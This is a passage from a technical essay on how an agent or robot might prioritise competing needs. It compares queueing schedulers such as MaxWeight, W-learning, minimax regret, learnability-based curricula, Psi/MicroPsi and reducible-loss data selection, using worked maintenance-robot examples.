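Whenever the total backlog exceeds $B/\varepsilon$, the sum of squares tends to fall, and the long-run average backlog cannot exceed $B/\varepsilon$. MaxWeight therefore keeps the queues stable under any load that some policy could keep stable, a property called *throughput optimality*. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (2025) lists proofs of it for a wide range of queueing models. The server doesn't need to know the arrival rates to follow MaxWeight.

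Once the robot has repaired the joint, $B$ is about 320 and $\varepsilon$ is about 8.9. The charge and dust deficits together therefore average at most about 36, compared with about 164 in the worst-first loop. The bound does not include the mast, whose index is zero.

However, the bound on the average total deficit grows without limit as the spare capacity $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and a finite average doesn't stop a robot's battery deficit from reaching 100, where the battery goes flat. MaxWeight also doesn't guarantee regular service. *MaxWeight Scheduling* (2015) notes that close to full load the queues are necessarily long, and individual queues may go a long time between services. One queue can also hold up another. *Max-Weight Scheduling in Queueing Networks with Heavy-Tailed Traffic* (Markakis, Modiano and Tsitsiklis, 2011) considers a flow of data that occasionally brings an enormous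 file. A steadier flow competing with it has to build up a comparable backlog before it gets a turn, so its expected delay can be infinite even though the server has enough capacity.

### Small jobs that never get a turn

If the robot also has a loose panel, with a deficit of 5 that does not grow and that one hour of work would fix, the panel's index is 25. The robot can serve only one of charge and dust in any hour, so the other has always grown by at least 4 points and has an index of at least 96. The robot therefore alternates between charging and cleaning forever and never fixes the panel. Those two jobs need only a third of its time, and it spends the other two thirds topping up a nearly full battery and wiping a nearly clean casing. It would still neglect the panel if it compared the exact costs an hour later, since fixing the panel gains 12.5 and charging gains at least 32. This is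 neglect without fixation, and it is consistent with throughput optimality because the panel's backlog stays finite, at 5.

Network engineers call this the last-packet problem. Liu and colleagues explain that MaxWeight eventually serves a neglected long-lived flow, because new data keeps arriving and the backlog grows until the scheduler has to serve it. A flow with a fixed amount left to send has no growing backlog, so it may stay in the network for ever. If short flows keep arriving, the number of stuck ones can grow without limit, even when another scheduler could have cleared them all. *Instability of MaxWeight scheduling algorithms* (Shneer, Borst and van de Ven, 2009) had already established this kind of instability. *Stochastic models for resource sharing in wireless networks* (van de Ven, 2011) describes a related cause: a scheduler that favours large backlogs misses the moments when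 users with small backlogs could send at their best rate. A robot that keeps developing minor one-off faults could accumulate them in the same way.

One repair, proposed in *Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks* (2010), is to weight queues by waiting time instead of backlog. The last packets' waiting time keeps rising until the scheduler sends them. Van Mieghem's version of the index, which uses the age of the oldest job, would get the loose panel fixed for the same reason. But waiting time also builds up for a need that effort barely reduces. If an hour at the mast achieved 0.01 points rather than nothing, the mast's waiting time would eventually outweigh the low rate, and the robot would go back to it.

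Liu and colleagues instead use a scheduler that records the best rate it has seen for each short flow and serves a flow when it matches that rate or can finish at once. To compare the short flows with the long-lived ones, the scheduler adds up the time slots that all the short flows would need. Small jobs then count as a group, so a pile of minor faults would get the robot's attention even though no single fault could.

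### Assumptions that drives can break

The joint violates the condition that the server can interrupt a job. *Nonpreemptive Scheduling While Learning Context-Dependent Service Rates* (Choi, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies a server that must finish whatever it starts, where the goal is to have as few unfinished jobs as possible at a set closing time. In one of the paper's examples, two jobs are waiting, with chances of 35% and 65% of finishing in any round. The server should start the faster job if one round is left, but the slower one if fourteen are left. In other cases it should start nothing and wait for a quicker job to arrive. No fixed ranking by rate can produce all these choices, even when every rate is known. Van Mieghem's theorem avoids this difficulty because it applies in a limit where each job is tiny compared with the delays, and a ten-hour repair is too long to fit that limit.

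*Decision-Epoch Matters* (2024) shows that when queues are available only some of the time, having to finish each job before switching also drastically shrinks the range of loads a server can keep stable. A solar-powered robot that had to finish the joint repair before charging, for example, could miss a sunny spell.

Another assumption is that postponing a job doesn't make it longer. This may not hold for a drive, since a patch of rust that takes an hour to remove today may take five next month. The order of work then changes the total amount of work, so the argument that a greedy choice can only redistribute that total no longer applies.

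Serving one need can also increase another. Bramson, D'Auria and Walton (2019), in *Stability and Instability of the MaxWeight Policy*, proved that when finished jobs move on to other queues, MaxWeight can fail to stabilise a load that another policy could handle. The robot would face a similar problem if driving to the charger covered it in dust. They also found a weighted version that is always stable, but its weights depend on how heavily loaded the system is, so the server would need to know the arrival rates, which ordinary MaxWeight doesn't require.

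If total capacity is too small, some backlogs must grow whatever the server does. Under MaxWeight, backlog multiplied by service rate then tends towards the same value for each competing queue, so a queue that the server clears half as fast ends up twice as long. Chan, Armony and Bambos show that a designer can choose other proportions by adding weights, and that MaxWeight then keeps the total backlog close to the minimum for those proportions during a long overload. For drives, these weights would determine which needs go most unmet when the agent cannot meet them all.

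Many small needs can also waste capacity. *Delay Analysis for Max Weight Opportunistic Scheduling in Wireless Systems* (Neely, 2008) gives an example in which delay grows at least in proportion to the number of queues under any scheduler, because many queues hold only a few leftover packets. The robot similarly wastes capacity when it spends an hour on cleaning that could remove 30 points of dust but finds only 5.

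### Learning the rates while working

MaxWeight doesn't need arrival rates, but it does need service rates, which the server has to learn if they aren't supplied. Researchers measure the loss from learning as *regret*, the extra backlog or holding cost compared with a scheduler that knew the rates from the start. In most learning problems regret keeps growing, because the learner has to keep trying options that look inferior. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (Krishnasamy, Arapostathis and colleagues, 2018) describes an exception. If a single server simply applies the c-mu rule to its current estimates, its total regret stays below a constant, however long it runs. The server gets what the paper calls free exploration, because whenever it clears all its queues it must have served every class, including those it had ranked last.

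Work from 2025 and 2026 extends this to harder settings. In *Queue Length Regret Bounds for Contextual Queueing Bandits* (2026), each job's service rate depends on its features, and the learner's excess backlog after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. *Algorithm for Contextual Queueing Bandits with Rate-Optimal Queue Length Regret* (2026) improves this to $T^{-1/2}$ by ending random trials once the server has enough data. It also proves that no method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors. At 10,000 rounds, $T^{-1/4}$ is a tenth and $T^{-1/2}$ is a hundredth.

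Such results require spare capacity. *Bandit-Based Rate Adaptation for a Single-Server Queue* (2025) studies a server that must learn how fast to transmit when it does not know how often each speed succeeds. With less spare capacity, the server must divide the range of speeds more finely and so test more options. *A Parameter-Free Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy for Queueing Bandits* (2026) notes that with no spare capacity, every policy's regret can grow in proportion to time.

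The robot has spare capacity, but it doesn't get free exploration. Suppose it has wrongly concluded from a power cut that its dock is useless. In Krishnasamy and colleagues' model, the server would eventually clear its other queues and then try the dock again. But the robot's floor gets dusty again every hour, so cleaning always has a positive index, while the dock's estimated index stays at zero. The robot keeps cleaning until its battery is flat.

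## Ranking drives by what they lose when overruled

To compute the priority index, a designer must supply a cost curve and a rate of reduction for every drive. A robot can learn a similar ranking from experience by recording how much worse each drive's outcome is when the robot acts for another drive. This difference is the drive's *loss if overruled*. If no action can relieve a drive, its outcome is equally bad whatever the robot does, so its loss is zero and the robot acts for other drives instead.

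### How W-learning measures the loss

Humphrys developed a method called W-learning on this principle between 1995 and 1997. It builds on Q-learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Each drive $i$ has its own rewards and learns a value $Q_i(x,a)$ for every action $a$ in every situation $x$. The value estimates the drive's total discounted reward if the robot takes that action now and serves only this drive afterwards. If the action brings reward $r_i$ and leads to situation $y$, the drive moves its estimate a little way towards

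$$r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Each drive then proposes its best action, $a_i$, with a weight $W_i(x)$, and the robot carries out the proposal with the highest weight. Every overruled drive compares what it expected from its own proposal with what it got, and moves its weight a little way towards the difference:

$$W_i(x) \;\to\; Q_i(x,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b)\big).$$

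Here another drive's action produced $r_i$ and $y$. Over many repetitions, the weight approaches the drive's average loss.

The leading drive does not update its weight. The robot has just taken that drive's best action, so the drive's measured loss would average zero, and updating would make its weight fall until another drive took over. The same would then happen to the new leader, and the lead would keep changing. When the leader's weight stays fixed, the contest ends once no other drive's losses can exceed that weight.

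However, this means nothing corrects a leading drive whose weight is too high. Humphrys guards against this at the start by setting every weight to zero or a random negative number, but that doesn't help if the world changes later. Suppose the maintenance robot built up a high weight for contact while it could still repair its mast, and the mast then snapped for good. Even after contact's Q-values had fallen to reflect the break, contact would stay in the lead until another drive's losses exceeded the old weight, and if none did, the robot would fixate on contact.

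### Tests in a simulated house

Humphrys tested his methods on a simulated house robot that moves around a grid of rooms, where it vacuums dirt, returns to a plug, follows strangers, avoids the family and puts out fires. The robot earns 1 point for picking up dirt and 5 for putting out a fire, and loses 0.1 for every step with an unseen stranger in the house. The test runs lasted 20,000 steps across 30 randomised houses, and the discount factor was 0.6.

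| Method | How the robot chooses | Values to store | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | one set of values for the whole task | 10.8 million | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program | fires, then people, then dirt | none | 8.612 |
| W-learning, partial view | highest learned loss, with each drive sensing only what concerns it | 1,600 | 13.446 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | a central controller learns which drive to obey | 9.6 million | 13.641 |
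| W-learning, full view | highest learned loss, with weights based on everything the robot senses | 9.6 million | 14.871 |
| W=Q | highest expected reward, ignoring losses | 1,440 | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | highest loss, computed afresh at every step | 1,440 | 18.212 |

A drive that senses only smoke cannot detect whether the dirt drive is pulling the robot the same way or the opposite way, so it averages its losses in both cases into one weight. The negotiated version avoids this without extra memory. All the drives choose from the same nine movements, so each already has a Q-value for any rival's proposal and can calculate its loss by subtraction. A random drive starts in the lead, and the drive with the largest loss replaces it if that loss exceeds the leader's own. This repeats until no drive can replace the leader. Over about 40,000 steps, the negotiation took 2.3 rounds on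 average and never more than five.

These results only partly support ranking drives by loss. The best method used losses, but the second-best did not, and it scored higher than both versions of W-learning proper. For the last four methods added to the comparison (W=Q and the three versions of W-learning), a genetic algorithm also searched for the sizes of the drives' rewards, and the table gives the best score it found. Some of the differences may therefore come from the search. Humphrys left open whether losses are worth calculating.

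His argument for them concerns small detours. Suppose two drives value two actions as follows.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Drive B | 0 | 0.9 |

Ranking by expected reward puts drive A in charge, because 1.1 exceeds 0.9, and the two drives collect 1.1 between them. Ranking by loss puts drive B in charge, because it would lose 0.9 if overruled and drive A would lose only 0.1, and the two then collect 1.9. A designer could get the same result by raising drive B's rewards, but Humphrys points out in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)* that this makes the result worse wherever drive A is the one that needs a detour. He suspects that the simulated house contained few such cases, because when two drives proposed similar movements, either movement usually benefited both.

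Every drive in the house could also earn its reward, so the scores do not show how well the methods avoid fixating on a need that cannot be met.

### From maximin to minimax regret

W-learning discovers losses only by trying out leaders, and it may settle on a choice that is not the best one available. If all the drives share the same actions, the robot can instead compare every action for every drive at once. Humphrys first considers maximin, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. It selects the action

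$$\arg\max_a \min_i Q_i(x,a).$$

As with the broken mast, a hopeless drive then controls the choice, and the robot picks at random or follows tiny differences in that drive's estimates. Humphrys's remedy measures each drive against its own best action:

$$\arg\min_a \max_i \big[\,Q_i(x,a_i) - Q_i(x,a)\,\big].$$

Decision theorists call this *minimax regret*. Regret is the gap between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved. Humphrys's version takes the maximum regret over drives, rather than over possible states of the world as in the textbook version.

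The maintenance robot shows the difference. Each drive's Q-value is minus the cost, $x^2/2$, of its deficit $x$ an hour from now. Charging lowers the charge deficit from 60 to 40, and without charging it rises to 64. Cleaning lowers the dust deficit from 30 to 5, and without cleaning it rises to 35. Nothing can restore contact, but the robot slightly overrates work at the mast, predicting a contact cost of 4900 there instead of 5000. Each table cell gives the cost, with the loss in brackets.

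| Action | Contact | Charge | Dust | Largest cost | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the mast | 4900 (0) | 2048 (1248) | 612.5 (600) | 4900 | 1248 |
| Charge | 5000 (100) | 800 (0) | 612.5 (600) | 5000 | 600 |
| Clean | 5000 (100) | 2048 (1248) | 12.5 (0) | 5000 | 1248 |

The robot goes to the mast because of a 2% error if it uses maximin, which here means choosing the option whose largest cost is smallest. With minimax regret, it goes to the charger, and it would go to the mast only if it overrated the mast by more than 1248, equivalent to about 13 points of deficit.

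When each action relieves only one drive, minimax regret always chooses the action that relieves the drive that would lose the most if overruled. That loss is close to the drive's priority index, which is its slope times its service rate. For charge, the index is 60 × 24 = 1440, and the exact loss is 1248.

Minimax regret can also select a compromise. Suppose the dock has a slow brush, and an hour of charging and brushing together would leave charge at 45 and dust at 15. The largest loss for either drive would be 212.5, so the robot would use the brush even though this isn't the best action for either drive.

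The rule counts only the largest loss, so one drive losing 0.5 outweighs three drives losing 0.3 each. A designer who cares about the total would object, since the three lose 0.9 between them. Humphrys worried that if the robot added up the losses, many drives with small losses could outweigh one that was about to enter a state from which it could never recover. He described two methods that use sums but did not test them.

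### Canonical cost in animals

The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara use a similar quantity, the *canonical cost*, to analyse animal decisions. It is the expected reproductive success that an animal gives up by taking a particular action now instead of the best one, assuming that it behaves optimally afterwards. Suppose a bird can expect 2.0 further surviving offspring if it feeds now and 1.9 if it hides. The canonical cost of hiding is 0.1, and that of feeding is zero. If the bird could expect no further surviving offspring whatever it did, every action would have a canonical cost of zero.

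W-learning uses the same kind of comparison, in which one step goes wrong and everything afterwards goes as well as possible. But canonical cost applies to the whole animal. Hunger and danger both affect reproductive success, so a biologist can weigh them on one scale. Humphrys's robot compares losses that come from separate sets of rewards, and larger rewards produce larger losses. A drive that gets 1 for success will win against an otherwise identical drive that gets 0.1. The reward sizes act as severity weights, and the designer or a search procedure has to choose them.

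### Why slow remedies rank low

Suppose a fault costs 80 per step until the robot fixes it, and the repair takes ten steps. If the robot starts now, it pays for steps 0 to 9. If it starts one step later, it also pays for step 10. Viewed from now, that extra payment is

$$80\,\gamma^{10}.$$

This is about 72 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 28 at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.6$, the value in the house-robot tests, it is less than 0.5. Discounting therefore lowers the priority of slow repairs, and the effect grows quickly with their length.

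Suppose a speck also lands on the camera lens at every step, and the robot loses 30 whenever it does not wipe the speck off. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot starts the repair, because 72 exceeds 30. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it wipes the lens instead. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never starts the repair.

Even at $\gamma = 0.9$, this is a mistake by the robot's own standard. Ignoring the speck for ten steps would lose about 195 in discounted terms, while ending the fault would save about 279. The robot makes the mistake because loss if overruled measures a delay of one step and assumes that the robot follows the drive from then on. If the robot overrules a drive at every step, the total loss is much larger than any single loss suggests. At $\gamma = 0.6$, neglecting the fault is the better choice even by discounted totals, because ignoring the speck would lose about 75 and ending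 the fault would save only about 1.2.

Removing the discount causes a different error. The robot would then fix the leaking seal in the queueing example before the jammed shutter, because an hour's delay causes a greater loss for the seal. The c-mu rule puts the shutter first because it is much quicker to fix, and this order gives a lower total loss. The loss from a one-step delay doesn't reflect how long the robot will spend on a drive once it starts acting on it.

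### Regret that practice cannot reduce

Minimax regret avoids hopeless drives only if it compares them with something the agent can achieve. A similar problem arises in *unsupervised environment design*, a branch of machine learning in which one program generates practice levels, such as mazes, and another program, the learner, trains on them. If the generator picks the levels on which the learner scores worst, it tends to produce impossible ones, much as worst-first sends the robot to its broken mast. Many designs therefore pick levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the learner's. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that this screens out impossible levels because the best policy fails on them too, which makes the gap small.

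A level can also have high regret that no amount of practice will reduce. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal in one arm, where the learner cannot see which arm. The right arm earns 1 and the wrong arm earns −1, so a learner that guesses averages 0. The best score in any one maze is 1, which leaves a regret of 1. Ordinary mazes in the example have a regret of at most 0.9, which the learner could reduce by practising. But the generator ends up choosing only T-mazes because their regret is higher, and learning stalls.

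*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) writes expected regret over a mixture of levels as the sum of the learner's shortfall from the best single policy for that mixture and *irreducible regret*. The irreducible part arises because the benchmark for each level is a policy that is given the level's identity in advance.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret levels first, then keeps the learner's behaviour on those levels fixed while training on levels the learner can tell apart from them. In one test, the learner had to choose the one correct lever out of 64, and the generator could hide or reveal the answer. The reward was ten times larger when the answer was hidden, so a standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on hidden cases. Both methods solved about 1 in 64 of these, which is chance. ReMiDi solved every visible case, while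 the standard method failed on them because it had barely practised them.

The same pattern appeared with four simulated walking bodies. Some levels required walking, and others required an arbitrary action that the learner could not observe. The average walking scores over ten runs were as follows.

| Body | Standard regret-based method | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
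| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, which they note had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. The tests show that regret can cause fixation but not how often it does.

The maintenance robot would make the same mistake if it measured its contact loss against a working mast. The loss would be about 5000 under every action, and the mast would dominate the choice as it does under maximin. Humphrys's formula avoids this by measuring each drive's loss against the best action available to that drive. This works only while the Q-values are up to date.

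### Choosing what the learner sometimes gets right

Another answer is to stop measuring the gap and estimate improvement directly. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, score a level by its *learnability*,

$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the fraction of attempts in which the learner solves it. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. The product is zero for levels that the learner always fails or always solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half.

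Exact regret is usually impossible to compute, so practical methods use approximations. Rutherford and colleagues found that these approximations tracked the success rate rather than regret. The levels that four such methods stored for practice had an average learnability of 0.01 to 0.02, and the learner already solved them 84% to 97% of the time. The levels selected by the researchers' own method had an average learnability of 0.22, and the learner solved them 59% of the time.

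To compare the trained learners, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels and looked at each learner's worst results. Choosing levels by learnability gave better results on the hardest levels in both robot navigation and a standard maze domain. In single-robot navigation, the methods were about equal when averaged over all levels. An idealised regret score, $1-p$ restricted to solvable levels, matched learnability in that setting. Without the restriction, the same score did poorly because it favoured unsolvable levels.

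Learnability does not distinguish success that varies by luck from success that practice could make reliable. A learner that guesses at random in the T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze gets the maximum score of 0.25 although there is nothing to learn. The method also needs extra trial runs to measure $p$, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in deterministic settings where each attempt either succeeds or fails.

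Later work has not settled on one measure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the learnability score. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) keeps regret but approximates it differently, and reports that this identifies challenging levels better. The full method's advantage is clearest in large environments.

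Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measure what a practice attempt changes. Their program makes a trial update to the learner's parameters $\theta$ and scores the level by

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\lVert\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the update follows the slope of the learner's objective, this is approximately the improvement it produces. On twelve human-designed mazes, the average solve rate over the middle half of results was 96.4%, against 80.8% for the best rival tested. On Craftax, a more complex survival game, the corresponding scores were 0.694 and 0.618, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The rivals did not include Rutherford and colleagues' method. The T-maze would probably mislead this score as well, since each lucky or unlucky guess can move the parameters without making the next guess any better.

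Researchers have also applied learnability to training language models on reasoning problems. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under most existing training methods, a model learns nothing from questions it always fails or always answers correctly. Training on questions with a high variance of success gave higher final accuracy and in some cases took only a third as many steps.

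However, a selector that ranks questions by learnability will pass over those the model always fails, even though they may still be solvable. For such questions, *QuestA* (2025) adds part of the solution to the prompt so that the model succeeds often enough to learn. The paper reports that the model then performs well on hard questions.

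## Estimating whether effort will help

The priority index is only as good as its estimate of the rate of reduction. In most of the examples so far, a designer supplied that rate, but an agent in a changing world has to keep estimating it.

### Four sources for the estimate

The designer can specify in advance how much an action will reduce a drive, as in The Sims, where objects advertise how much they will relieve each need. If the charging dock's manual gives a rate of 20 points an hour, the robot can use that figure before it has ever charged. But a manual describes the equipment as it was when someone wrote it, so a robot relying on the radio mast's manual would still expect the mast to provide radio contact after it had snapped.

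The robot can instead count how often an action works. After $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, a common estimate of the chance of success is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which the robot multiplies by the size of a typical success. Five failures at a new job bring the estimate down from 1/2 to 1/7. Five failures after 95 successes leave it at 0.94, and it would take 95 failures in a row to bring it down to 1/2. A robot with a long record of successful charging would therefore keep returning to a dead dock. Giving recent attempts more weight shortens the delay, but then a short run of bad luck can make the robot give up on a working dock.

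A third method is to measure recent progress by subtracting the present deficit from the deficit an hour ago. This needs no definition of success, but when the agent is learning a skill, it measures how much the skill has grown rather than how well the agent performs. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) uses four facets of competence, including performing a task well and noticing that one's skills are growing. A robot that docks perfectly every time performs well but shows no growth. Growth matters when the robot chooses what to practise, but when its battery is low it needs the action that works. Another facet is noticing that an action has consequences, intended or not. A robot that counted every visible effect as progress would judge polishing the mast worthwhile because it makes the mast shine.

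Recent progress can also include changes the robot did not cause. If rain washes the robot while it is cleaning itself, the dust deficit falls quickly and cleaning seems more effective than it is. *Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) discusses controllability, a measure that avoids this problem. One version is the difference in reward between the best action and an action chosen at random. In heavy rain, the robot gets clean whatever it does, so the controllability of dust is close to zero.

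Boureau and colleagues are mainly concerned with when a person or animal should put effort into a decision instead of following a habit. They offer this rough rule:

$$\text{net benefit of control} \approx \text{controllability} - \text{average reward}.$$

The average reward stands for what the agent could have earned by spending the same time on something else. They point out that comparing an action with this average is short-sighted, because it ignores effort that pays off only later. The robot's joint needs this kind of effort, since nine hours of repair show no progress.

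The last method is to compare the deficit with a reference that shows how low it can go, such as the readings of a similar robot. Effort might remove the gap between them. The comparison shows how much the deficit could fall but not how fast, and it works only if both robots face the same obstacles. As with regret, if the agent's mast is broken and the reference robot's is intact, the agent's need for contact looks reducible when it isn't. A badly run reference robot causes the opposite mistake: if it never wipes its lens, dirt that the agent could wipe off looks unavoidable.

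Combining methods helps because they fail on different needs. Examples are the broken mast, the half-repaired joint, and a dock whose power has just come back after a long cut. Judging by the manual and the healthy robot, effort will help in all three cases. Judging by the robot's own success rate and recent progress, it will help in none. In fact, effort will help with the joint and the dock but not with the mast.

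### Need times expected success in Psi and MicroPsi

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner built a product of this kind into Psi, a theory of how needs, emotions and thinking interact. *Das Leben von Ψ*, by Dörner, Schaub and Detje, describes a computer model of the theory in which a simulated steam engine lives on an island with 45 places. The engine needs water and oil and has to avoid falling rocks. It also needs certainty, which it gains by predicting events correctly, and competence, which it gains by getting things done.

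The needs compete for control, and the engine acts on the one with the greatest motive strength. In the simplest case,

$$\text{motive strength} = \text{strength of the need} \times \text{expectation of success}.$$

A need with no expectation of success gets no control, but the product leaves out how much a success would achieve and how long it would take. If success is equally certain for every need, Psi's rule is the same as worst-first. The maintenance robot would start by repairing its joint, whose deficit is 80, while its charge deficit rose from 60. After six hours the charge deficit would reach 84 and take over, wasting the work on the unfinished repair.

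Psi also has a selection threshold, which protects the current task from interruption. A threshold of more than 16 points would let the robot finish the repair, but the battery would go flat as it finished.

A need gains strength the longer it goes unmet. The model adds up the deviation signals over time and takes the logarithm of the sum, which slows the growth. If the contact deviation has stood at 100 for 1,000 hours, its strength is $\ln(100{,}000) \approx 11.5$. A charge deficit that has stood at 60 for one hour has a strength of $\ln 60 \approx 4.1$. If charging is certain to work, the robot would go to the mast only if it put the probability of success there above about 0.36. Without the logarithm, the threshold would be 0.0006.

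The expectation of success depends partly on the need itself. In Psi, strong needs raise arousal, and high arousal makes the engine compare situations less carefully. The engine then makes short, crude plans and overestimates their chance of success. A severe but hopeless need could therefore raise its own priority.

Every satisfied need raises the engine's competence level, and every unmet need lowers it. When competence is low, the engine hesitates and gives up sooner on searching its memory for a solution. A broken mast could therefore reduce the engine's confidence that it can find its charger.

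MicroPsi, Joscha Bach's extension of Psi, separates the strength of a need from its urgency, which depends on how little time is left to act. When the agent considers a future event that would satisfy a need, it generates an anticipated reward of

$$c\,s\,\frac{r}{1 + k\varepsilon}.$$

Here $c$ is the agent's confidence that the event will happen, $s$ is its skill at taking advantage of the event, $r$ is the size of the satisfaction, $\varepsilon$ is the time until the event, and $k$ sets how steeply the agent discounts delay. Unlike Psi's simple product, the formula includes the size of the satisfaction and the delay. With $c = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $k = 0.25$, a satisfaction of 20 points four hours away is worth 5.

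MicroPsi's version of the selection threshold can also help an agent escape fixation. A strong, urgent goal makes the agent harder to distract, but low general competence makes it easier to distract. Each failure at a goal lowers competence, so a robot that repeatedly fails at the mast should gradually become easier to distract from it.

*Das Leben von Ψ* offers mostly qualitative support for Psi. Dörner and colleagues show that the engine passes through recognisably human phases, from trial and error through planning to routine, and they describe stricter comparisons with people that researchers could make. The simulated episodes do not compare the selection rule with worst-first or any other rule.

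### Reducible error in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have run tests of that kind, though on what a program should learn from rather than on bodily needs. Prediction error takes the place of the deficit. A program that seeks out its largest errors will be drawn to things that nobody can predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues demonstrated this, which became known as the noisy-TV problem, in 2018 with an agent that was rewarded for surprise as it explored a virtual maze. When they added a television whose channel the agent could change at random, the agent learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly.

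Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 rewarding the reduction of error instead of its size. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner used a version of this reward, called *learning progress*, in a robot dog in 2007. The robot divided its possible actions into regions, compared its recent errors in each region with earlier ones, and favoured regions where the errors were falling. A television showing random images produces large errors that never fall, so watching it yields no learning progress. Some later versions use the absolute value of the change in error, so the learner also returns to skills it is losing.

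Learning progress is hard to measure when there are thousands of possible goals, because the learner has to try each one repeatedly. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on a language model predicts its progress on a goal from its results on similar goals. In the paper's tests, only the agent that used this method mastered all of a large, changing set of goals.

Comparison with a reference is the basis of *reducible holdout loss*, or RHO-LOSS, which Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues introduced in 2022. Loss is a measure of a model's error on an example. They first trained a separate model on data kept aside for the purpose, then scored each candidate example by

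$$\text{loss of the model in training} - \text{loss of the reference model}.$$

A mislabeled photograph gets a low score because both models do badly on it. An example the main model has already learned also gets a low score, because that model's loss on it is low. At each step, the method took a large batch of candidates and trained on the highest-scoring 10%. On Clothing-1M, a collection of about a million web images with many wrong labels, it reached the same accuracy as random selection in one eighteenth of the training steps, and its final accuracy was 2% higher.

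DoReMi (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) applies the comparison to whole categories of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. The researchers trained a small reference model on the usual mixture, then a second small model that gave more weight to categories with high *excess loss*, meaning its loss minus the reference model's loss, or zero if that was negative. They then trained a model about 30 times larger on the resulting mixture. When the training text came from the Pile, a standard collection, the larger model's average accuracy on test tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the original mixture, and it matched the original's accuracy after 2.6 times fewer steps. Like maximin, the method protects the worst category, but it defines the worst as the one whose loss is furthest above an achievable level.

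Later tests were less favourable to both methods. In 2023 Kaddour, Key and colleagues compared several efficient training methods on equal computing budgets, counting the time spent choosing examples. For the language models BERT and T5, RHO-LOSS gave no advantage over ordinary training with a well-chosen learning-rate schedule. In *Aioli* (2025), Chen, Hu and colleagues compared methods for mixing text categories, including DoReMi, and found that none consistently beat taking equal amounts from each category. A method can therefore identify reducible error correctly and still bring no overall gain if the scoring takes a lot of computing time or random selection already works well.

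Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent choose its goals by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the surprises it can expect along the way. The intermediate terms cancel, much as they do in Keramati and Gutkin's sum of drive reductions, and leave

$$U = V - \hat V,$$

where $V$ is the value the agent would actually achieve by pursuing the goal and $\hat V$ is its current estimate of that value. Goals it has mastered score zero because it already knows their value, and hopeless goals score zero or less. Like the learnability score, the measure favours goals of middling difficulty.

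For the maintenance robot, this measure would be a poor guide to daily work, since a dock that charges as expected scores zero. (Gershman also describes a mixture of $U$ and ordinary value, which would give the dock some weight.) But the measure gives a high score where the robot makes its worst kind of mistake, believing that a working dock is useless, because $V$ is high and $\hat V$ is zero. However, the robot would have to anticipate $V$, and its belief that the dock is useless stops it from finding out.

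### How a wrong estimate avoids correction

Suppose the robot sorts samples from a tray that refills as fast as the robot empties it, so the sorting deficit stays at 35. An hour of sorting removes 2 points, so the index for sorting is always 70. The charge deficit is 60 when a power cut begins, and it rises by 4 in every hour without successful charging. The robot estimates its charging rate at 20 points an hour and, after each attempt, moves the estimate halfway to the result.

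| Hours elapsed | Charge deficit | Estimated charging rate | Charge index | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 1200 | tries to charge, fails |
| 1 | 64 | 10 | 640 | tries to charge, fails |
| 2 | 68 | 5 | 340 | tries to charge, fails |
| 3 | 72 | 2.5 | 180 | tries to charge, fails |
| 4 | 76 | 1.25 | 95 | tries to charge, fails |
| 5 | 80 | 0.625 | 50 | sorts samples |
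| 6 | 84 | 0.625 | 52.5 | sorts samples; the power returns |
| 10 | 100 | 0.625 | 62.5 | stops with a flat battery |

The estimate was reasonable at hour 5, when the dock was not working. It was wrong from hour 6, but the robot was no longer testing it, so the neglect was self-confirming. The robot did not return to the dock as its deficit grew, because even a flat battery gives an index of only 62.5.

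Animals can behave in a similar way. Boureau and colleagues define *learned helplessness* as a change in behaviour in which an agent stops trying to cope after being in situations where it has no control over outcomes. In a 1967 experiment, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Some dogs could end the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but could not stop them. The researchers then moved the dogs to a box where jumping over a barrier would end the shock. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, but most of the others stayed and endured the shocks.

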